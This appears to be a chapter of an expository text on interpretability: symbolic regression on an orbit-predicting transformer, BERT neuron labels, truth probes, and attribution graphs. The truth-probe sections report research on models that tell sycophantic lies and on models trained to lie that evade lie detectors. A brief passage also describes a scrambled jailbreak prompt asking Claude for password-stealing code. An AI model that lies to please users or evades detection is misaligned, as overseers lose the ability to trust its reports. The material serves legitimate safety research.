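Balmer found his formula by hand. Software can now search for formulas that fit a set of numbers, including numbers taken from a neural network. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to a network that predicts the motion of planets. Kepler had described planetary orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The paper tests whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's law.

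### A network that predicts orbits

Each of the 10 million simulated solar systems has up to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The orbits range in size from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The planets do not pull on one another, so every orbit is an ellipse.

The network, a transformer with 109 million weights, received the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months and learned to predict the next position. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU, and the network predicted a bin much as a language model predicts a word. On new systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet does not move. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

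Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further on a new task, to predict the force on a planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets. The network's predictions for the remaining points were poor. As a check, they gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities. It averaged the forces at the two most similar points where the true force was supplied, and its predictions were good.

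### Formulas for the force

Newton's law gives the size of the gravitational force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict F for thousands of systems, then applied symbolic regression to the predictions to see what law they followed.

Like the student with the pendulum, symbolic regression adjusts a formula's constants, but it also searches for the formula's form. Vafa and colleagues used a program called PySR, which starts with random formulas, repeatedly alters and recombines them, and keeps those that fit well for their length. The formulas could use addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and contain up to 20 symbols, twice as many as Newton's law requires. When they ran the search on the simpler method's predictions, it found Newton's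 law every time.

They ran it on five samples of 1,000 network predictions, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Fitted formula, apart from a constant | Effect of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | Force tends to grow |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | None |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | None |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Force rises and falls, and is sometimes negative |
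| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | None |

The three formulas without r always give values between 0.54 and 1, so the force they predict never varies by more than a factor of 1.9. Under Newton's law, moving a planet from 0.3 to 42 AU weakens the force by a factor of 19,600.

The network lacked some of the information it needed, because the size and period of an orbit reveal the star's mass but hardly depend on the planet's mass when the star is much heavier. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses. In these pairs both bodies move visibly, and the relative sizes of their orbits give the ratio of the masses. The formula fitted to this network's forces was F ∝ m₁e^(−r), which still omits m₂. Between 10 and 20 AU it falls by a factor of 22,000,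 while Newton's law falls by a factor of 4, so missing information about the masses is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up the state of the system. Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns to others when the data allow several. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, then after a few examples of a new quantity it should generalize as though the quantity depended on the state. The test, which they call an inductive-bias probe, has five steps:

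1. Invent a quantity by taking a random weighted sum of the six numbers that describe the state, and calculate it at one point in each of 100 orbits.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those 100 values.
3. Repeat this with new quantities until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs. For each pair of inputs x and x′, average the squared difference between the predictions, (m(x) − m(x′))², over all the copies m.
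5. Do the same with a reference model that receives the true state, and compare the two sets of averages.

A hundred values do not determine a function, so no single set of predictions is correct. But most copies should give similar predictions for inputs in similar states, and not for inputs in very different states. If a network generalized from the state, plotting its averages against the reference model's would give points along the diagonal. The orbit network's points were far from the diagonal. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones. The network trained on pairs of similar masses also did badly, even when it had already been given two values for each test orbit.

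This result depends on how we measure similarity, though not on symbolic regression. A network that stored each orbit as an ellipse and a position along it could hold the same information as the state and still score lower, because the distances between orbits would differ.

Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn by fine-tuning networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello to output the state of the board. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to have learned enough about the board to predict a legal move, which was all their original training had required.

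### Whether the network or the formula is at fault

The strange formulas could mean that the network had not learned Newton's law, or that the formulas misdescribed what it had learned. Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves "as if it constructs different laws for each sample". But the five galaxies were random samples from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. It gives the same output for an input whichever sample the input is in. The disagreement between the formulas is therefore better evidence about the search than about the network. If no short formula fits well, a small change in the sample can change which one fits best. The check with the simpler method showed that PySR finds a short law when the predictions follow one, but not that its formula means much when they don't.

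A formula fitted to a network can be useful and still misrepresent it. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) describes equations fitted to a network that predicts how soon a planetary system becomes unstable. Both the network and the equations have a systematic bias, but the equations' bias is larger and shrinks as they become more complex.

The poor force arrows are better evidence that something was missing from the network, because they involve no fitted formula. But fine-tuning changes the weights and might damage what the network had learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this objection and proposes reading physical quantities from the activations of an unchanged network. On orbital data, this method recovers a force proportional to 1/r² where methods that alter the network fail, which weakens the case that the information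 was absent. As with any probe, however, the network may not use what the method finds, and anyone can calculate 1/r² from the input positions.

### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in how Vafa and colleagues had trained their network. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn from examples which bins are close together. A linear probe on the trained network's lists explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, leaving a typical error of about 11 AU. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map cannot work out distances reliably, let alone forces. They concede that it might store a better map in a form that a linear probe would miss. The network predicted positions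 well, so it probably had some usable map.

They then trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates instead of bins. When these networks extended an orbit from their own predictions, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the training inputs largely fixed this. With the best amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better than bins for every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when the training set was large, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

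The networks still did not compute forces accurately until Liu and colleagues restricted how many earlier positions they could use. In Newtonian mechanics, two positions are enough if the time step Δt is short:

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − Δt² GM **r**(t)/r³,

where **r** is the planet's position relative to the star, r is its distance and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. A network with a longer history can instead fit an ellipse. With the star at the origin, every point (x, y) on the orbit satisfies

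r = p − ux − vy,

where p, u and v are constants for that orbit. Three positions determine them, and any further positions help to average out errors.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity in the activations. The table gives the share of variation that the best probe explained.

| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
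| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The probe for force leaves a hundred times as much variation unexplained in networks given 100 positions as in those given two. But the networks given 100 positions predicted orbits better. At a distance of 1 in the simulation's units, gravity moves the planet by only 0.04 per step, so small errors in two positions can be larger than its effect. Someone who chose the network with the most accurate predictions would therefore choose the one that fits ellipses.

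These simulations were easier than the original ones because GM was 1 for every orbit, so the force per unit mass depended only on position and the network never had to infer a star's mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would also work better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

Liu's blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, concludes that the network in the original study had learned Kepler's model. But the evidence for ellipses comes from the new networks, which used ordinary coordinates. Liu also makes a broader and more convincing argument that several different models can do equally well when the only task is to predict simple orbits, and that more varied tasks may be needed to favour Newton's.

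Another way to encourage a network to compute forces is to change its input. *Drawing Auxiliary Lines* (Yang, 2026), a small project, kept the 100 positions but added the output of a second network designed to represent interactions between bodies. The probe score for forces minus the score for ellipses rose from −0.273 to −0.115, so the network moved towards forces but still represented ellipses better.

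### Adding physics to the training

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the long history but changed the training. In one version, the network also had to output each planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14 AU². With a target that varies along the orbit instead, the average was 2.02 AU², but angular momentum did better in only three of the five runs, so its constancy may not be what helped.

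They also repeated the force test, with 25 true forces for each orbit. They scored each predicted arrow by the cosine of its angle from the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The ordinary network averaged 0.337. The best version averaged 0.544, equivalent to an arrow about 57° off. It used positions relative to the star and had also learned to predict how its own activations for a planet would change over time. Yet the correct arrow points from the planet to the star, and the input contains both positions.

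When Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the best version fell to 0.413 and the ordinary one to 0.271. The star's mass doesn't affect the direction of its pull, so a network that had learned to point the force at the star would not have got worse. These results come from a single training run of each version, but they support the original finding that a network can predict orbits and still be poor at producing forces.

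More accurate predictions did not always mean better physics either. Letting the network use the distances and relative motions of the bodies cut the squared error from 0.20 to 0.06 AU² but made the angular momentum of the predicted orbits drift more. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, similarly found that some networks controlling simple mechanical systems, such as a pendulum, performed their tasks well although their internal predictions of the motion were inaccurate.

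The later work doesn't change the finding that the original network failed to produce forces, but it makes the failure look less like a general limit of transformers, because encoding and the length of the history both affect what a network learns. The experiments also weaken the conclusion that a network without Newton's law must rely on many unrelated rules, since a single rule, that the orbit is an ellipse, works for every isolated planet. Finding where that rule breaks down would require simulating planets heavy enough, and close enough together, to pull each other off their ellipses.

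## Neuron labels and truth directions found on one dataset

The symbolic search on the orbit network produced a different formula for each sample of predictions. Labelling part of a network by reading the inputs that activate it can lead to the same problem. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a label that seemed obvious in one collection of sentences often changed in another.

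### One neuron with three labels

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its last layer represents a whole sentence as a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron. Researchers commonly find out what a neuron responds to by running the model on many sentences and reading those that give that neuron the highest values.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the same network on sentences from three sources, starting with 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The top questions for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. In 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie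 from a coat.

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from these collections and another sample of Wikipedia. Each set was the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted sum of all 768 numbers), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random.

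| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences seldom had them. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections, and random directions had patterns as often as neurons did. A clear pattern in a neuron is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent the pattern.

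### Why the labels changed

BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so sentences about one subject form a cluster. The four collections also occupy different regions, and a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. The top ten sentences in any direction tend to come from clusters at the edge of a collection's region, so they share those clusters' subjects.

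Suppose someone tries to learn the meaning of "north" from a list of the northernmost towns in Italy. Most are German-speaking towns in the Alps. The same list for mainland Norway would be mostly fishing ports. Each list has a clear pattern because neighbouring towns are alike, but neither pattern is what "north" means.

The labels also depended on the annotator, since one found patterns in 56% of the directions and another in 92%. Unusual sentences turned up repeatedly too. For example, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the labels still changed between collections after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 10% of the Quora sentences.

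Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each band. Within one collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It rose steadily in all four collections, or fell steadily in all four, for only about 1.6% of pairs. That is far above the chance rate of roughly one in 100 million, but nobody could have picked out those pairs from a single collection.

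Researchers can also label a neuron by its effect on the output. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next word and argues that these neurons are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. It also uses more varied text, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

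### Training a probe for truth

A researcher who trains a probe chooses the meaning first and then looks for activations that match it. To make a truth probe, the researcher collects statements with known answers, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". The language model processes each statement, and the researcher records its activations, **h**, at the end of the sentence in one layer. The simplest probe then calculates

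p = 1/(1 + e^(−**w**·**h**)),

where **w**·**h** is a weighted sum of the activations. Training adjusts the weights **w** until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The list of weights, **w**, is called a truth direction.

Every number in **w** is a fitted factor, and these numbers often outnumber the training statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), for example, fitted 4,096 weights to 1,116 statements about cities. Such a probe can easily overfit, so only its performance on other statements is informative.

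AUROC, a common measure of a probe's performance, is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random true statement than to a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, and all four scored 1.0 on unseen statements. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, which shows that the original probes were using something the model had learned.

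In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth, with fairly good results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes were small neural networks instead of single directions. Accuracy on new topics ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capital cities, although the capitals overlapped with a training set about cities.

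### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then added "not" to the test statements. In one layer, probes that had been 82% accurate on scientific facts were only 37% accurate on the negated versions. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 77% to 46%. Training the probes on the original test statements, together with negated statements about the other subject, raised accuracy only to 57% for scientific facts and 63% for companies.

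They concluded that the probes had probably found a property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". More negated examples could rule out the first property. The second is harder to rule out, because people can only label statements whose truth they agree on.

They also tested a method that Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022, which needs no labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, training minimizes

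(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages probabilities near one half. A perfect truth detector makes this expression zero, but so does a probe that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to hide the grammatical difference. In Levinstein and Herrmann's version the adjustment failed, and in one layer the probe gave an average of 0.990 to affirmative statements and 0.012 to negated ones. Its accuracy was 57%, and the lowest possible for this method is 50%.

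### A second direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by adding a second direction. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A simplified version of their account is

**h** ≈ **m** + t**G** + ta**P**,

where **m** is the average activation for statements of that kind. **G** is a general truth direction, and **P** is a truth direction that reverses when the statement contains "not".

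True and false affirmative statements differ along **G** + **P**, so a probe trained only on these will find something close to that sum. True and false negated statements differ along **G** − **P**. When the probe is applied to them, the gap between its scores for true and false statements is proportional to

(**G** + **P**) · (**G** − **P**) = |**G**|² − |**P**|².

If **P** is longer than **G**, this is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. If they are equally long, the probe can only guess on negated statements. You cannot detect this problem from affirmative statements alone, because a is always 1 and **G** and **P** always appear together.

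With both kinds of statement in the training data, Bürger and colleagues could estimate **G** separately. They then tested the method on 52 scenarios in which a language model had a reason to lie, such as a sales job, and reported 93.8% accuracy. An earlier summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for the method without labels.

### Correction factor or mechanism

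**P** resembles Fresnel's lost half-wavelength in that Bürger and colleagues added it to explain a known failure and estimated its value from labelled activations. But **P** may also have a meaning, because the product ta is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without its "not". For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so t is 1, a is −1 and ta is −1, which matches the fact that "Paris is in Australia" is false. The network might first compute whether Paris is in Australia and then apply the "not".

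If so, **P** should be stronger in early layers and **G** in later ones. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. At layer 7, **P** accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and **G** for about 10%. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and **G** dominated by the middle layers.

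The transfer results also match the formula. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities scored almost 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10, but did well in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues think the two directions reflect a stage of the model's processing. The balance between **G** and **P** at layer 12 is therefore a fitted description of that layer, but the change from layer to layer is evidence for a two-step calculation.

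This evidence is only a correlation. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a pattern of activations counts as a network's belief only if the network uses it. To test whether the model uses **P**, a researcher could add **P** to the activations in an early layer. If the two-step account is right, the model should become more likely to accept affirmative statements and less likely to accept negated ones. Adding **G** in a later layer should make the model more likely to accept both. Disabling the components that apply the "not" should leave **P** strong in later layers. The researcher would have no reason to expect these results if **P** were only a correction factor.

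We have so far learned more about general truth directions from experiments that change activations. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found that several directions can reliably flip a model's answers to factual statements. So if moving activations along one direction changes an answer, that direction isn't necessarily the model's only representation of truth.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared a general direction that identifies truth in many domains with directions specific to one domain. They added each to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may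 be a mixture that a probe can detect but the model does not use.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation and attribute the negation failure to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic with Llama 2 7B, but beat chance on four topics with Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. But beating chance is a low bar, and Bao and colleagues used only one layer of each model. Some of the difference between models may reflect how fully each had processed the "not" by that layer.

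Later studies also varied the task and the kind of lie. Poulis and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Ying and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counting cities in a list of two | Counting cities in a list of five | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
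| One of five kinds of truth | Lies to please the user | about 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |
| Statements made under an instruction to be dishonest | Five kinds of truth | about 0.28 | Ying and colleagues |

In the counting task, the model reads statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on other lists of five, so the information was present, but the probe trained on lists of two did not detect it. Statements with lists of five are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that length contributed to the failure.

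The five kinds of truth are definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one of them worked well on the others. To collect lies that please the user, Ying and colleagues asked a model science questions, then asked again after a user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth performed close to chance on these lies.

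When a model is instructed to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues count its true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe would therefore score near 0 on these statements if it detected literal truth, and near 1 if it detected honesty in their sense. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they did not reliably detect either.

Further training of the language model can also make a probe perform worse. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth and tested them on lies that please the user. The probes scored 0.74 with the base version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model and 0.62 with the version trained as a chat assistant.

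A single probe trained on every domain did well on all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, similarly got better transfer by training on more than 40 datasets. Ying and colleagues infer that general truth directions exist even where a probe trained on one domain misses them. But their combined probe was trained on examples from every test domain, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie. They warn that even broadly trained detectors might miss new kinds.

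They accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains by comparing the probes' directions, weighted by how much the activations vary in the test data. This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Calculating it requires data from the new domain and a probe trained there, so it can explain a failure to transfer but cannot predict one in an unfamiliar domain.

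### Wording, format and language

The wording of a prompt can change a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared a model's activations for a plain statement and for the same statement preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles. Adding the question also improved probe scores in some cases. The one-step arithmetic probe's score on simple facts rose from 0.96 to 1.0.

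Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that, across more than 2,000 probes on models from four families, true and false statements became harder to separate as their wording became less like the models' training text. The paper attributes this to the models' knowledge, which it says relies on superficial features. If that is right, a better probe would not solve the problem.

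A reader of *Truth is Universal* asked Bürger whether the direction **G** might be a combination of narrower features, and so could fail on French text, for example. Bürger answered that **G** had worked on new topics and new types of statement, but that they could not rule out such a combination without testing many more changes of this kind.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) measures how well probes transfer between languages, though its probes detect grammatical errors rather than falsehoods. Across 17 languages, probes transferred less well between languages that differ more in structure, with a correlation of −0.66. But some of this apparent failure to transfer came from four probes that did no better than chance even in their own language. Without those four languages, the correlation was −0.47, so structural difference explained about half as much of the variation.

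### Lies that a model has learned to tell

*Did You Lie?*, a 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests four lie detectors on much larger models. The 31 models have between 2 billion and a trillion weights. Two of the detectors are probes that read activations, the third uses the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, and the fourth reads the model's written reasoning. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models.

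The study also trained 13 models to lie and used their written reasoning to check that they still held the belief they were hiding. Both probes and the detector based on answer probabilities did much worse on these models. The study concludes that existing lie detectors cannot support confident claims about when a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other methods.

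## Attribution graphs and the error terms that complete them

To train a truth probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such decision. It is a second network that learns a large collection of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations **h** as a weighted sum of a few of them:

**h** ≈ a₁**d**₁ + a₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given input. Training brings the sum close to **h** while penalizing the use of many features. Researchers then label the features, mostly by reading the text that activates them.

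Researchers could label the network's own neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the concepts.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes them. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each position separately, and uses a few features to predict the MLP's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a version for the AI company Anthropic in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer l is

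ŷ_l = Σ W_(j→l) a_j, for j from 1 to l,

where a_j lists the strengths of the features that read from layer j, and the weights W_(j→l) turn them into a contribution to layer l. All these weights are fitted factors, since training chooses them to match the network on a large sample of text. The table describes the largest transcoders for a small research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. A token is one of the short pieces of text that a model reads.

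| Model | Features | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

A small reconstruction error does not prove that the features are the ones the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation in artificial data with known features but recovered only 7 to 9% of those features. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

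### Making the match exact

Ameisen and colleagues replaced only the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They had excluded easy prompts by keeping only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors build up from layer to layer, because each layer receives activations that are already slightly wrong and unlike those in the transcoder's training data.

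To study a particular prompt, they build a local replacement model, which matches the original exactly. They run the original on the prompt and record three things:

- the attention patterns, or how much each position draws on the earlier ones;
- the numbers by which the network divides its activations to rescale them;
- the error terms, which are the differences between the true output of each MLP at each position and the transcoder's prediction.

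They then hold all three at the recorded values. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a prompt of ten tokens needs 170 error terms, each a list of numbers.

For example, suppose an MLP's output is 2p + 4q, where p and q are properties of the input. The transcoder has a feature for p but none for q, so it predicts 2p.

| Prompt | p | q | Network | Transcoder | Error term | Transcoder plus A's error term |
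|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Adding 4 to the transcoder's prediction of 6 for prompt A gives the actual output of 10. The same correction would spoil the prediction for prompt B, where the transcoder is already right, and would be only half of what prompt C needs, although C has the same output as A. Ameisen and colleagues avoid these mistakes by calculating new error terms for every prompt, but the match is then exact whatever the transcoder predicts. If it had predicted 1,000 for prompt A, an error term of −990 would still have made the match exact.

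The student with the pendulum could do the same thing by adding a separate correction to each timing. The formula would then fit every swing the student had timed but would not predict the next one. Fresnel's lost half-wavelength was a single correction that had to work for every fringe, so measurements could show that it was wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it farther away. They do not present the exact match as evidence that the replacement works in the same way as the original model. Unlike Bernoulli's correction for the pendulum, a local replacement model gives no way to estimate its error in advance, although researchers have proved error bounds for some very small networks.

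### Reading a graph

With the recorded values held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the prompt, earlier features and error terms. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Each error term has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, because the method doesn't explain where it comes from. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

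For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. On the last-digit path, some features respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promote answers ending in 5. The paths combine to give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues can also derive why the network needs an intermediate step like "6 plus 9". Before applying its threshold, a feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers. The contributions for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. If a feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, so no feature can pick out exactly the pairs that add up to 5 in a single step. The argument also applies to the network's own neurons and, unlike an error term, holds for every pair of numbers.

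The error terms' share of a graph varies between prompts. To measure it, Ameisen and colleagues traced the influences on the output back to their origins, ignoring whether each was positive or negative. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence came from the words of the prompt and 39% from error terms. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, 63% came from error terms.

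When text is unusual, error terms can account for almost everything. One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that steals passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to its cause. Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised, since the prompt was so unlike the transcoder's training data. This kind of failure is at least visible in the error terms, unlike a wrong label on a feature.

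Fixed attention patterns leave another gap, which the error terms do not measure. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word should be "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

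### Testing a graph by intervention

An exact match on one prompt is automatic, so evidence for a graph has to come from changing something. Ameisen and colleagues change the strength of a feature in the original network and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies. In the addition example, reversing the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model were adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

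Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic too. With attention patterns held fixed, changing feature A is almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on feature B, because the graph's arrows are calculated from the same weights that produce this effect. It is more informative to test whether the change in B then affects feature C and the output as expected. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues disabled every feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influences calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the graphs put all the effects in the right order.

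They also compared the effects of making the same change in the original network and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 and the normalized squared difference was about 0.4. Two arrows of equal length, 37° apart, would give both figures. The disagreement grew considerably with each further layer, and the effects diverged even more in size than in direction. Graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's effects in the next few layers than for its effects many layers later.

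Fixed error terms help explain this. If a change to an earlier feature reduces q from 1 to 0 on prompt A, the network's output falls from 10 to 6, but the error term stays at 4, so the local replacement model still gives 10. Larger transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, but their local replacement models responded to changes slightly less like the original network.

The successful tests of individual graphs were also quite lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. They often had to reverse a feature, sometimes at several times its original strength, because switching it off had too little effect. They describe this validation as very coarse.

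### Features on unfamiliar text

A graph applies to one prompt, but the labels on its features are supposed to apply to other prompts too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none. Many features seemed from their labels to produce a particular word, but each was active in only some of the contexts.

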